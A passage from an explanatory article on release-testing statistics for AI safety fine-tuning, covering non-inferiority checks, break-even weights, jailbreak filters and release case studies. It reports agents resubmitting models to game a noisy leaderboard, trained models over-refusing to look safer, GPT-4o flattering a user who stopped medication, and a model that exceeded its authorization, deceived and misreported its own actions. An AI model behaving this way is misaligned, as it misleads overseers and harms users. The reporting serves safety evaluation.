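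| Power seeking | Llama-3.2-3B | 41% | fell |
| Hallucination | Llama-3.2-3B | 40% | fell by 9.5 to 12.0 points |
| Concealing uncertainty | Olmo-3-7B | 39% | fell |
| Sycophancy | Qwen3.5-2B | 26% | fell |

The safety gains carried over to other tests. The top method beat the untrained model for all ten failures on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. Methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. Chen and colleagues then used Petri, a tool in which one model talks to another and tries to provoke bad behaviour. The trained models did better for almost every failure and conversation length.

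Twenty-eight safety researchers contributed 30 ideas for seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea for each failure, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favours the agents, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a result. In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The resulting model closed 65% of the safety gap, while the version Anthropic released closed 72%.

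To protect general ability, the evaluator gave every trained model 300 questions from MMLU, 200 school mathematics problems from GSM8K and 200 prompts from IFEval, which tests instruction-following. It rejected a method only if the trained model's 95% interval on one of these tests lay entirely below the untrained model's interval. With scores p₀ before training and p₁ after it, on n items, that happens only when

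p₀ − p₁ > 1.96 × [√(p₀(1 − p₀)/n) + √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n)]

Suppose the untrained model scores 80% on 200 items, with an interval of 5.5 points either side, and the trained model scores 68%, with an interval of 6.5 points either side. The first interval reaches down to 74.5% and the second reaches up to 74.5%. Because they just touch, the 12-point drop passes. The limit depends on the starting score, and Chen and colleagues put it at roughly 11 to 13 points.

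Some of this leniency comes from comparing two separate intervals. An interval on the difference would exclude zero after a drop of a little over 8 points, and pairing the answers would lower that threshold further. But the test would still require evidence of a loss, rather than evidence that any loss is within tolerance, so a drop too small for it to detect would still pass.

So all ten winning methods passed the check, although instruction-following fell every time. MMLU scores held steady or rose in eight cases and GSM8K scores in seven, but GSM8K fell by 10 points in the reward-hacking case. Chen and colleagues write that the check rules out a collapse and does not certify that ability is unchanged. However, the abstract of their PDF version describes the methods as "preserving general capability", which the web version softens to "largely preserving". Even the softer wording overstates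 how well the methods preserved instruction-following.

Checking the ten results one at a time can't reveal the pattern, because any single drop could be chance. Ten drops out of ten are much harder to explain that way. If training had no effect and the cases were independent, all ten would fall in about 1 in 1,000 studies. The cases aren't independent, because they share five starting models and the same 200 prompts. Counting each starting model once raises the probability to about 1 in 32, which still points to a real loss.

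The check had to run within minutes on every method, and a quick test is a reasonable way to weed out badly damaged models during a search. In further runs, agents optimized a single jailbreak benchmark, HarmBench, and the evaluator added a check for over-refusal. The methods it rejected had closed 80.1% of the gap, compared with 28.6% for those it accepted. Across these single-benchmark runs, some rejected models answered as few as 6% of harmless requests. But passing a quick check isn't enough to justify release, so a developer who runs a search like this should put the final candidate through a much larger non-inferiority test.

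### Choosing among many candidates

The candidate that wins a large search usually owes part of its score to luck. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that each of their winning scores is too high because it is the highest of roughly 150 noisy ones. If 150 methods were equally good and each score had a standard error of 3 points, the best score would be about 8 points above the methods' true value, on average. Real methods differ in quality, so the bias is normally smaller.

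Some agents exploited the noise by resubmitting the same model in the hope of a better score. The researchers flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods as cheating, and 26 of these were such resubmissions. One agent, in its reasoning, called this "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". One lucky resubmission reached the top three on its leaderboard, though none of the winning methods came from cheating. Averaging all the runs of a model would remove the incentive to resubmit it.

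A search also tends to produce candidates close to the limits of what the checks allow. In two week-long runs, twelve agents tried to improve ten safety behaviours at once in larger models. Because refusing more requests is an easy way to look safer, the evaluator rejected any model that over-refused measurably more than the starting model. In the run on GLM-4-32B, 69 of the 73 rejected models failed for this reason. One of them scored 48.0 on safety, more than twice the winner's 21.6.

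The winner only just passed. On a scale from 1 to 10, the starting model's over-refusal score was 1.011 and the winner's was 1.047, with an interval from 1.024 to 1.071. The check would have rejected the winner if the bottom of that interval had been above 1.024. In the run on Qwen2.5-72B, the winner passed by 0.001. These increases in over-refusal are tiny, but with a looser check, a search that gains from refusing more would probably stop near the looser limit, and the harm would be larger.

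Selecting from many candidates also raises the chance of releasing a harmful model. In the simulation by Zhang and colleagues, each of the 100 harmful candidates had about a 3.6% chance of passing, yet at least one almost always passed unless the developer split the 5% error budget among them.

That protection requires each candidate to pass at the 0.05% level, which raises the multiplier in the non-inferiority rule from 1.645 to 3.29. On the example's instruction-following row, the allowance for uncertainty would grow from 2.5 points to 5.0, so a candidate would need a measured gain of 2 points to pass.

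It is usually better to search freely on development data, choose one candidate, and test only that one on fresh items. The final test can then use the full 5% significance level, however many candidates the developer tried beforehand. Chen and colleagues did something similar when they chose which leaderboard leaders to audit by comparing scores on the held-out benchmark. That made the benchmark part of the selection, and they used the Petri audits as the final test.

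### Combining the rows

A release needs one decision, so the developer also needs a rule for combining rows. Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024), in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, set out the rule that Spotify uses when it tries a product change on some of its users. It has four kinds of metric:

- **Success metrics** are what the change should improve. At least one has to show a significant gain.
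- **Guardrail metrics** have tolerances, and every one has to pass a non-inferiority test.
- **Deterioration metrics** get a test for evidence of harm.
- **Quality metrics** check the experiment itself, for example whether users were divided between the two versions in the planned proportions.

In one of Spotify's examples, a change is meant to increase the time people spend listening to music. Podcast listening is a guardrail metric, in case the extra music replaces it, and the share of users whose app crashes is a deterioration metric. Spotify also tests every success and guardrail metric for deterioration.

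If a gain on any one of several success metrics is enough, a useless change gets several chances to pass by luck, so each metric needs a stricter significance level. Guardrail metrics need different treatment because testing several of them doesn't give a bad change this advantage. With two success metrics, each could be tested at 2.5%. Both jailbreak rows in the example would pass at that level, but the company should insist on the gain in the held-out row.

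Side-effect rows that all have to pass need no such correction. If at least one row has a true loss beyond its tolerance, the candidate can be released only if that row passes its test, which happens at most 5% of the time. Requiring other rows to pass as well can lower that chance but not raise it. This holds for any number of rows, whether or not their results are related.

The 5% limit covers only rows where a failure stops the release. In the example, the approvers may overrule a failure on coding or over-refusal, so the limit does not cover those two rows.

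Testing each slice at a stricter level than necessary can block many good candidates. Zhang and colleagues simulated a candidate that improved by 1 point on every slice, again with a tolerance of 2 points and 512 items per slice. With 8 slices, it passed 69.4% of the time when each slice was tested at the 5% level, and 15.7% of the time when the 5% was split among them. Splitting the 5% lowered harmful releases from 2.6% to 0.3%, but they were already below the 5% target without splitting.

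Even without the extra strictness, the same candidate's chance of passing fell from 96.0% with 1 slice to 23.9% with 32. In the invented example, a candidate with no true loss would have about a 63% chance of passing instruction-following, 86% for coding and 99% for over-refusal. If the results were independent, it would pass all three only 53% of the time. Schultzberg and colleagues therefore say that when teams plan a test, they have to correct its power, meaning its chance of passing a good change.

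Related rows are less of a problem, because they tend to pass or fail together. When the 32 slices in the simulation shared all of their random variation, the good candidate passed 95.7% of the time instead of 24%. Increasing the test size to 2,048 items per slice made it pass essentially every time, even with 32 independent slices.

Spotify's rule also matters for over-refusal in the example, which is within its tolerance but has both bounds on the harmful side of zero, so an uncorrected deterioration test would flag it. Both results can be right, because the candidate probably refuses slightly more, and the approvers decided beforehand that they could accept a small increase. The flag belongs in the notes, where it can prompt someone to read the 17 new refusals, but it shouldn't stop the release.

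Passing every guardrail is not enough to justify a release, because a candidate could lose a little on every row without exceeding any tolerance, and that would leave users worse off.

### How many items the test needs

The developer can work out beforehand how large a test has to be. Let s be the standard deviation of the item results, t the tolerance and L the true loss that the candidate is assumed to have. For an 80% chance of passing a one-sided 5% test,

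n = [(1.645 + 0.842) × s / (t − L)]²

The 1.645 sets the 5% error rate and the 0.842 sets the 80% power. For the instruction-following row, s is about 34 points, the standard error of 1.52 times the square root of 500.

| Assumed true loss (points) | Room left within tolerance | Prompts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | about 800 |
| 1 | 2.0 | about 1,800 |
| 2 | 1.0 | about 7,100 |
| 2.4 | 0.6 | about 19,800 |
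| 3 | 0 | no number is enough |

The 500-prompt test was therefore too small even for a harmless candidate. Spotify plans its guardrail tests on the assumption that the change has no effect, which here would mean 800 prompts. That assumption makes sense for a new button in a music app but is too optimistic for safety training, where earlier releases may give the developer good reason to expect a loss of a point or so. The developer should plan the test around the largest loss it would still accept in a release, and 1 point would be a reasonable choice.

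If the developer wants an 80% chance that all three side-effect rows pass, it can divide the 20% risk of a wrong rejection equally among them, or 6.7% each. Each test then needs about 60% more items. The instruction-following test would grow from 1,800 prompts to about 2,900 if the true loss is 1 point.

The company could now retest the same candidate on 1,800 fresh prompts. The allowance for uncertainty would shrink from 2.5 points to 1.3, so the candidate would pass with a measured loss of 1.7 points or less, but would fail again with 2.4. Allowing a retest also raises a bad candidate's overall chance of passing from 5% to almost 10%, because it gets two attempts. If the company thought it might want a second test, it should have reserved part of the 5% for it in advance, for example by running both tests at 2.5%.

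Small slices need the most new data. In experiments on handwritten digits, Zhang and colleagues treated each digit as a slice, with a tolerance of 3 points. In one experiment, they continued training the incumbent on only half of the digits, and overall accuracy fell from 94.8% to 73.0%. Mixing the old and new weights restored it to about 94.9%. In another, they continued training on all ten digits, and accuracy rose to 95.9%. They ran each experiment five times, and all ten candidates they put forward failed.

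Each digit had only 35 to 37 test images. The researchers used a worst-case bound valid for any kind of score, and with so few images it allowed about 41 points for uncertainty. To pass, a candidate would have needed to beat the incumbent by 38 points on a digit the incumbent already read correctly more than 90% of the time, which is impossible. Reducing the allowance to 3 points would take about 6,700 images per digit.

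These candidates would still have failed under a less cautious calculation. Even if two models agreed on all 36 images of a digit, an exact 95% bound would still allow a loss of 8 points. A developer with slices this small has to collect more data, merge some slices, or accept that it cannot promise a 3-point limit on each one.

### The objection that the strict rule blocks good changes

The non-inferiority rule blocks some good candidates, which can leave users exposed to harm. While the company in the example gathers more prompts, its users stay on the current model, where 22% of the held-out jailbreaks succeed, compared with 15% on the candidate.

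*Safe Meta-Policy Design with Risk Control* (Zhou, Li and Zhu, 2026) treats the release decision as a scheduling problem. A developer keeps training new versions as data arrive and must decide when to replace the one in use. The method seeks the schedule that gives users the most benefit over time while limiting the expected number of updates that make things worse. The larger the improvement is compared with the noise, the more often the developer can safely update. In the paper's mathematical model, halving the ratio of improvement to noise makes the best waiting time four times as long.

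Zhou and colleagues' analysis also suggests that reducing the permitted risk can add fairly little waiting time, since each tenfold cut adds a roughly fixed amount to the wait instead of multiplying it. But they assume that new versions get better on average as they learn from more data, and they tested the method on simulations and data from a stroke trial. Safety fine-tuning can make some abilities worse on average, and waiting for more data would not change that.

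For a single release, a larger test is usually the better response to the objection. Raising the number of instruction-following prompts from 500 to 1,100 would increase a harmless candidate's chance of passing from 63% to 90%. Switching to the no-detected-harm rule would pass almost every harmless candidate without any new prompts, but it would also pass 63% of candidates that lose 5 points. That rule is better suited to flagging possible losses across many minor rows that have too little data for a proper test.

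If delay is especially harmful, say because attackers are already using a jailbreak that the candidate stops, the approvers can agree before the test to accept a higher error rate. Raising it from 5% to 10% reduces the number of prompts needed for a true loss of 1 point from about 1,800 to about 1,300. This would not have changed the result in the example, because even at a 20% error rate the unfavourable bound on instruction-following is a loss of 3.7 points, still beyond the tolerance.

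## Weighing the gain against the loss

A candidate that passes all its blocking rows has usually still lost something, and the approvers have to judge whether the gain is worth the losses. The candidate in the example should not have reached this stage, because the test could not rule out an unacceptable loss on instruction-following, which is a blocking row. But it resists jailbreaks much better, so someone will probably propose waiving the row. Before agreeing, the approvers should work out how much each prevented jailbreak would have to be worth to justify the waiver.

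### From percentage points to events

The values in the difference column can't meaningfully be added together, because the points in each row are percentages of different things. The candidate gains 7 points on held-out jailbreaks and loses 2.4 on instruction-following, 0.5 on coding and 0.5 on over-refusal, but the net gain of 3.6 points is meaningless. The 7 points are a share of jailbreak attempts, which may be very rare, while the half point of over-refusal is a share of harmless requests, which make up nearly all traffic.

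Multiplying each difference by its base rate (how often that kind of request occurs in real use) puts the rows in the same unit:

events per million requests = 1,000,000 × base rate × difference

Suppose that 100 requests in every million are jailbreak attempts and that 30% of requests carry explicit instructions like those in the test.

| Event | Requests of this kind per million | Difference (points) | Change per million requests |
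|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers, held-out rate | 100 | −7.0 | 7 fewer |
| Harmful answers, development rate | 100 | −12.0 | 12 fewer |
| Wrongful refusals | 999,900 | +0.5 | about 5,000 more |
| Failed instructions | 300,000 | +2.4 | 7,200 more |

If a tenth of requests involved coding, the coding loss would add another 500 failures. That is too few to change the comparison much, so the calculations below leave them out.

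### Break-even weights

The events still differ in how much harm they do. Let h, r and f be the weights the approvers give to one harmful answer, one wrongful refusal and one failed instruction. Using the held-out rate, release is worthwhile if

7h > 5,000r + 7,200f

If r and f are both 1, h must be more than 12,200 / 7, or about 1,700. With the development rate, h must be more than 12,200 / 12, or about 1,000. So approvers who waive the row are claiming that one harmful answer is as bad as at least 1,000 to 1,700 spoiled ordinary requests. If attackers made ten times as many attempts, the break-even weight would drop to between 100 and 170.

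The approvers only need to agree on whether the weight is above or below the break-even point. The weight depends on what the jailbreaks produce. Most people would accept thousands of failed requests to prevent one answer that really helps someone make a bomb, but not to prevent one tasteless joke. If only a tenth of the successful jailbreaks in the example are serious and the rest hardly matter, the change makes 10,000 to 17,000 requests fail for each serious jailbreak it prevents.

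A refused instruction may be counted as both a refusal and an instruction failure. If all 5,000 extra refusals were also instruction failures, the total would be 7,200 and the break-even weight would be between 600 and 1,030.

Sampling error has a larger effect. When the European Medicines Agency tested numerical methods on five drugs, one group stress-tested a drug studied in very few patients by entering the unfavourable end of each important interval. The drug still beat the placebo, but by only 5 points on a 100-point scale. The same test on the example, using the 95% intervals, gives 1.7 harmful answers prevented, 9,800 more refusals and 16,100 more failed instructions, which raises the break-even weight to about 15,000. All three results are unlikely to be that bad at once, but an approver who would still release the candidate at a weight of 15,000 doesn't need to worry much about the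 measurements.

### Why test results may not hold in real traffic

Jailbreak success rates depend heavily on who wrote the prompts. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested filters that Anthropic built to block help with weapons. Without the filters, about 14% of one set of attacks succeeded against a safety-trained Claude model, compared with 86% of another set. The first set came from people who had often changed the meaning of the question to get past the filters. For the second set, the researchers had discarded any prompt that failed against a model without safety training. The grading rules also differed, and neither figure is the success rate among real users.

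Refusal rates also differ between public test data and real use. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) adjusted two sets of filters so that each refused 0.1% of requests in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. On Anthropic's own traffic, one set refused 0.073% of requests and the other 0.038%, almost a twofold difference.

Attackers also try again when they fail. If each attempt had an independent 22% chance of success, someone who made 20 attempts would succeed at least once 99% of the time. At the candidate's 15%, the figure would be 96%. One person's attempts are not independent, but the candidate may still block many attempts while most attackers eventually succeed.

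The base rate is hard to measure. If the true rate of jailbreak attempts is 100 per million, someone who reads 10,000 random requests will find only one on average, and more than a third of the time will find none. A developer can instead have a sensitive classifier pick out suspicious requests for people to check, but this misses attempts that the classifier doesn't recognize.

Before release, a developer can also use shadow deployment, which means running the candidate on live requests without showing users its answers. Cunningham and colleagues did this with their final filters for a month starting December 1, 2025. Shadow deployment shows how often the candidate would refuse real requests, but not how attackers would adapt.

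### Weighted scoring

When a table has many rows, approvers may want a single total for each option. Multi-criteria decision analysis produces one, and the European Medicines Agency used it in its five trials. Assessors use a value function to convert each result to a score from 0 to 100 based on how good or bad it is. Then they give each row a weight, multiply each score by its row's weight, and add up the results for each option.

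The weights depend on the range of each scale. Assessors ask how large the difference is between 0 and 100 on one scale and how much they care about it compared with the same difference on another. This is called swing weighting. Here is one possible version for the invented candidate, with straight-line value functions:

| Row | Results scored 0 and 100 | Incumbent's score | Candidate's score | Weight |
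|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out jailbreaks | 30% and 0% | 26.7 | 50.0 | 0.5 |
| Instruction-following | 70% and 100% | 46.7 | 38.7 | 0.3 |
| Over-refusal | 5% and 0% | 80.0 | 70.0 | 0.2 |
| Weighted total | | 43.3 | 50.6 | |

The candidate wins by about 7 points, with weights of 0.5 for jailbreaks and 0.3 for instruction following. These weights look moderate, but they make one harmful answer as bad as 5,000 failed instructions, because the jailbreak scale covers only 30 harmful answers per million requests while the instruction-following scale covers 90,000 failures. An approver who would reject that ratio if someone stated it openly could easily accept these weights.

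Changing a scale without changing its weight can reverse the decision. If the jailbreak scale ran from 100% to 0%, the incumbent would score 78 and the candidate 85. The candidate's advantage on that row would shrink from 23.3 points to 7, and with the same weights the candidate would lose overall by 0.9 points. Anyone who presents a weighted total should therefore also state how many ordinary failures count as much as one harmful answer.

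The total is most useful for finding out which disagreements about weights would change the decision. In the Agency's example of an invented arthritis drug, the lower dose scored 55 and the placebo 44, with 42.7% of the weight on harms. The placebo would score higher only if that share rose to about 74%, so assessors could disagree quite a lot about the weight on harms and still recommend the drug. In the table above, the incumbent scores higher than the candidate if the jailbreak weight falls below 0.27 and the other two weights stay in the same ratio to each other.

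### Should severe harms have a price?

Many people will object that no number of refused recipe requests can justify helping someone make a nerve agent. With linear scoring, enough small losses can outweigh any harm, and each harmful answer counts the same however many there are.

A curved value function solves part of this. In the arthritis example, a drug that gave no patients cancer scored 100 on the cancer row. The score fell to 50 if 0.5% of patients developed cancer, to 20 at 1%, and to zero at 2%. The rise from zero to 0.5% lowered the score ten times as much as the rise from 1.5% to 2%. A developer could also bend the curve the other way, if it thinks that a few harmful answers are tolerable but that many would be a disaster. With either curve, gains on other rows can still make up for a loss on this one.

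In *RADE*, Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026) propose separating two kinds of harm. Failures with a defensible cost, such as a mistaken refund, count against a system's benefits. Severe harms, such as a dangerous clinical error, get a maximum probability, and no benefit can make up for exceeding it. The authors would compare benefits and costs only for systems within all the limits.

Hard limits also have problems. In the example, the incumbent lets through about 22 harmful answers per million requests and the candidate about 15. If the limit were 25, both would pass, and the approvers would still have to weigh the gain against the loss. If it were 20, only the candidate would pass, and the company would have to release it however many ordinary requests it spoiled. If it were 10, neither would pass, and the company would have to add another safeguard or withdraw the product. Whoever set the limit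 would still have had to weigh the harm it prevented against what users would lose.

Even so, limits are the better method for the worst harms. People can set them before they know which candidate will benefit, and the limits hold however popular an improvement elsewhere is. The objection is much weaker for the ordinary jailbreaks that make up most of the example. A company that would not trade those for any gain would have to refuse nearly everything. For harms in between, when nobody has agreed on an exchange rate, Abbas and colleagues suggest showing the result over a range of rates so that readers can see whether the choice changes the ranking.

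### Are the weights invented?

The weights are judgements, and people will choose different ones. In the arthritis example, the assessors found it hard to compare deaths with the drug's strongest measure of improvement. They eventually gave a rise in deaths from 0% to 3% the same weight as a rise from 0% to 100% in patients who improved that much. If both scales are linear, one death counts the same as 33 patients with strong improvement. Those patients also met two looser standards with their own weights, and including these lowers the figure to about 16. The assessors probably wouldn't have chosen either number if asked directly.

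But approvers who leave out the weights still have to judge how much each gain and loss matters, just as they do without tolerances. The European Medicines Agency argues that because these judgements are subjective, people should state them openly so that others can challenge them. Assessors can then try each other's weights, and they can stop arguing about them if the conclusion stays the same.

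Nineteen participants completed questionnaires before and after the Agency's workshops. Their agreement that the process could easily test different perspectives rose by almost 3 points on a 7-point scale, the largest change on any of the 20 questions. The answers are opinions collected by the people who ran the workshops, and they don't show that the method led to better decisions.

Assessors in the workshops also tended to give everything a high weight. To counter this, the organizers asked whether the weights added up sensibly. If three rows have weights of 100, 70 and 30, for example, the last two together should matter exactly as much as the first. The organizers listed as a limitation that they did not record the assessors' reasons for their weights. A company should record these reasons and, as with the tolerances, fix the weights before the tests run.

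### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

The Constitutional Classifiers are a real case with figures for the gain and the losses. In the 2025 version, one filter checked the user's request, and another checked the model's answer as it appeared and could stop it. Anthropic trained both on examples that a model wrote from a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden topics.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack the prototype and offered up to $15,000 per successful report. In an estimated 3,000 hours or more of attempts, none of them got answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. But the prototype's filters refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which Sharma and colleagues call impractical.

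They then built a second version that covered only chemical weapons. Before choosing how strict to make it, they set limits on wrongful refusals. For example, refusals on longer WildChat conversations could rise by at most 0.5 percentage points. Within those limits, they chose the settings that stopped the most jailbreaks. Jailbreak success fell from 86% to under 5%. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, the refusal rate rose by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations, and running the system took 23.7% more computing power.

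If 100 requests in every million were attacks of this kind, these filters would prevent at least 81 harmful answers and cause 3,800 refusals, or about 47 refusals for each harmful answer prevented. If there were only one such attack per million requests, the ratio would be about 4,700 to one. Many people would accept even that for chemical weapons. The increase in refusals was more noticeable on chemistry questions, so it would affect students and chemists more than other users. The refusal rate also depends on which topics the filters cover. With the same methods and a constitution that also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the rate of wrongful refusals was about 1.74%.

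Cunningham and colleagues later compared four systems. They counted a jailbreak as serious if it got detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions.

| System | Computing cost (first system = 100) | Serious jailbreaks found | Refusals per million requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for request and answer | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 730 |
| One filter that reads both together | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 380 |
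| Cheap filter first, expensive one if needed | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 360 |
| Final system | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 500 |

The final system first checks the model's internal activity, which takes almost no computation, and sends only about 5.5% of traffic to a separate filter. It uses by far the least computation of the four, but refuses 140 more requests per million than the system above it. Anthropic accepted the extra refusals in exchange for an eightfold cut in computation and, possibly, better protection.

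The evidence for better protection is weak. At the first system's rate, testers would have found an average of 3.7 serious jailbreaks in 198,000 attempts, and one or none about 12% of the time. The systems also guarded different models, and the test questions changed over time. Most of the fall in refusals that Cunningham and colleagues emphasize, from 0.38% in the 2025 paper to 0.05%, came before the new design, since the first system in their own comparison already refused only 0.073%.

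### Choices between yes and no

Suppose the company in the example could use fewer safety examples to train a milder version that prevents 4 harmful answers per million requests and spoils 3,000 ordinary ones. That is 750 spoiled requests for each harmful answer prevented, compared with about 1,700 for the original candidate. Moving from the milder version to the original would prevent 3 more harmful answers and spoil 9,200 more requests, or about 3,100 for each additional harmful answer prevented. Approvers who would accept at most 2,000 spoiled requests to prevent one harmful answer should prefer the milder version, and those who would accept 5,000 should prefer the original.

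Choosing the version with the smallest loss per harmful answer prevented would be a mistake, because a version that does almost nothing can have an excellent ratio. Abbas and colleagues compare a system that completes 20% of requests at 1 cent per request with one that completes 90% at 10 cents, where a correct answer is worth a dollar. The first has the higher ratio of value to cost, 20 compared with 9, but its net value per request is 19 cents, compared with 80 cents for the second.

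The company could also send only suspicious requests to the candidate and let the incumbent answer the rest. Suppose a classifier picks out 5.5% of traffic, including 90% of the jailbreak attempts. The company would prevent about 6 harmful answers per million requests. If the losses fell in proportion to traffic, only about 670 ordinary requests would be spoiled, and the break-even weight would drop from about 1,700 to about 110. The losses probably wouldn't fall that far, because harmless requests that sound dangerous would go to the candidate too. If all 5,000 extra refusals were among the suspicious requests, the break-even weight would be about 860.

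Releasing the candidate to only some users is of limited use here. The company could keep the incumbent available to customers who depend on its instruction-following, but attackers would look for a way to use the incumbent too. Restricting access works much better when the new model has a dangerous ability than when it has a safety improvement that the old one lacks.

A staged release starts with a small share of users, and the company decides in advance what result would end it. For example, it might give the candidate to 1% of users, compare them with another 1% who stay on the incumbent, and roll back if the candidate's rate of wrongful refusals is more than 1 percentage point higher. The company should also decide in advance who can order the rollback and how often to check the results, because frequent checks make a false alarm more likely. With a million requests a day, a full release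 of the candidate would spoil about 12,200 requests each day, and a 1% release about 122.

The losses would also show up quickly. Detecting a rise in wrongful refusals from 1.0% to 1.5% with 80% power takes about 6,100 requests in each group, which is less than a day's traffic at this scale. People would have to judge which refusals were wrongful, since live requests aren't labeled in advance. Confirming the fall in jailbreak success from 22% to 15% would take about 380 attempts in each group, or more than a year at 100 attempts per million requests. A short trial can therefore show whether the losses are as expected, but the company has to rely on its tests for the gain. Rare disasters are also hard to rule out, because after 10,000 requests without one, the true rate could still be as high as 300 per million.

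### OpenAI's two Astra decisions

OpenAI used several of these options for GPT-6 Astra. In August 2026, it slowed the model's development and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI had defined its Critical level in advance. One way for a model to reach it is to find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help.

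OpenAI released the model on September 3 in several tiers. Fortune (2026) reported that only certain partners got its most advanced cyber abilities, while approved customers in OpenAI's Daybreak programme could use it for common defensive tasks. Paying ChatGPT users and outside developers were to get access "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

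The restrictions had drawbacks. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that its safeguards might mistake legitimate work for misuse. The staggered rollout also frustrated users, and chief executive Sam Altman apologized for it, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*.

In jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of prohibited cyber requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, according to National CIO Review's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches 'Critical' Cybersecurity Level*. The share that got through therefore fell from 41% to 8.5%, about a fifth of what it was. But Astra is also better at hacking. If a successful jailbreak of Astra does more than about five times as much damage as one of Sol, the expected harm per attempt has gone up. That possibility is a good reason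 to keep the strongest abilities away from most users as well as train the model to refuse.

OpenAI made a different decision about GPT-6.1 Astra, the more persistent successor, and shelved the release planned for October. When the model exceeded its authorization, it sometimes turned to outside tools even though that could be unsafe, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that it also showed more deception than its predecessor and in some tests did not accurately disclose what it had done. Saachi Jain of OpenAI said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points, which suggests that OpenAI set a minimum standard for them, although she also spoke of a trade-off. Neither article gives the size of the gain or the losses, so outsiders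 cannot work out a break-even weight.

Restricting access probably made more sense for GPT-6 Astra than for GPT-6.1 Astra. Much of the danger from GPT-6 Astra came from people who might misuse it, and OpenAI could keep its strongest abilities away from most of them. GPT-6.1 Astra could exceed its authority even while working for someone with good intentions, so vetting users would not have removed the problem. A staged release is also less safe when a model misreports its own actions, because users may not notice the failures that should trigger a rollback. OpenAI plans to investigate the cause of the decline and keep refining the underlying model.

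### When the weights are public

A developer that publishes its weights gives up most of these options. It can publish a milder version, but it cannot limit who uses the copies, make users keep a classifier in front of the model, or roll the copies back.

The gain in safety may also disappear. According to the Frontier Model Forum, a few dozen harmful examples can be enough to undo safety training. Anyone who has the weights can do this, and if the incumbent's weights are also public, attackers can keep using those instead. The candidate could therefore prevent almost none of the example's 7 to 12 harmful answers among determined attackers, while its ordinary users would still have the refusals and failed instructions. Those users could also go back to the incumbent, so a loss of ability does less lasting damage than a dangerous new ability.

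A rough calculation shows how much stricter the standard should be for severe harms. Suppose a developer takes 10 days to discover a dangerous flaw in a hosted model and one more day to roll back the change. If people used a published copy for three years, they would be exposed to the flaw for about 100 times as long. To keep the expected harm the same, the developer could accept only about a hundredth of the chance of such a flaw, assuming that use continued at the same rate.

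Before publishing a model's weights, a developer should fine-tune the candidate to remove its safety training and measure what it can do afterwards. Blocking rows for dangerous abilities should use those results instead of the original model's refusal rate. The developer can also offer the model through its own servers for a few months first, so it has a chance to find serious flaws while it can still roll the model back.

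## How good-looking tables have misled

All the steps so far assume that each row measures what its label describes. In the cases below, the results looked good but that assumption was wrong. A loose check on general ability, a lucky rerun or a new harness can also make a candidate look better than it is. The problems in these cases came from which tests the developers ran, how they averaged the scores, what the test items contained, and how the models behaved when they treated a prompt as a possible test.

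### A missing row: GPT-4o in April 2025

OpenAI began rolling out its sycophantic GPT-4o update on April 24, 2025. The automated tests and the A/B test had looked good, but some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI launched the update anyway because of the positive signals from users.

The new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects some of the reports. One user wrote that they had stopped taking their medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT answered that it was proud of them. OpenAI watched early usage and feedback over the weekend and began the rollback on Monday, April 28.

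The A/B test missed the problem partly because it measured something close to what the training had rewarded. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Its A/B tests use the same kind of rating, along with side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so a model trained to please people would do well in them too. Even with fresh users, the test's measure was no more independent of the training than a score on development prompts.

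None of the other tests covered sycophancy. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time, and sycophancy was against the company's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave. But nobody had asked the hands-on testers to look for it, and some of them were more worried about changes in tone and style.

A sycophancy row would have been easy to add because public test sets already existed, as Georgetown Law points out. A developer can find gaps like this by checking which test covers each of its own rules for the model. But a test of whether the model agrees with false statements might have missed its encouragement of rash decisions. The tests also needed to include conversations about personal problems, and OpenAI admitted that it had not focused on how many people used ChatGPT for such advice.

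The testers' unease was harder to use, because few models would ship if every vague worry stopped a release. But OpenAI could have asked the testers for the conversations that bothered them, then had other people compare both models' answers to the same prompts without knowing which model wrote which. That would have added a row to the table for the testers' concern within a day or two.

OpenAI changed its launch process afterwards. It said it would:

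- add sycophancy tests to the checks before deployment
- block launches over problems with personality, reliability, deception or hallucination, even if the only evidence is a rough measure or testers' judgement and the A/B test looks good
- give spot checks more weight in the final decision
- sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch
- announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations

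Three months later, Georgetown Law noted that OpenAI had published only general descriptions of its fixes and had not arranged for anyone outside the company to verify them. OpenAI also had not disclosed what score a model needed for release. Outsiders therefore could not tell whether the new process would have stopped the April update.

### Tests too narrow: Claude Code in March and April 2026

Claude Code is Anthropic's tool for programmers. In the spring of 2026, users complained that it had got worse, and the company eventually traced the complaints to three changes. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* gives the dates:

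| Change | In use | Purpose | What users got |
|---|---|---|---|
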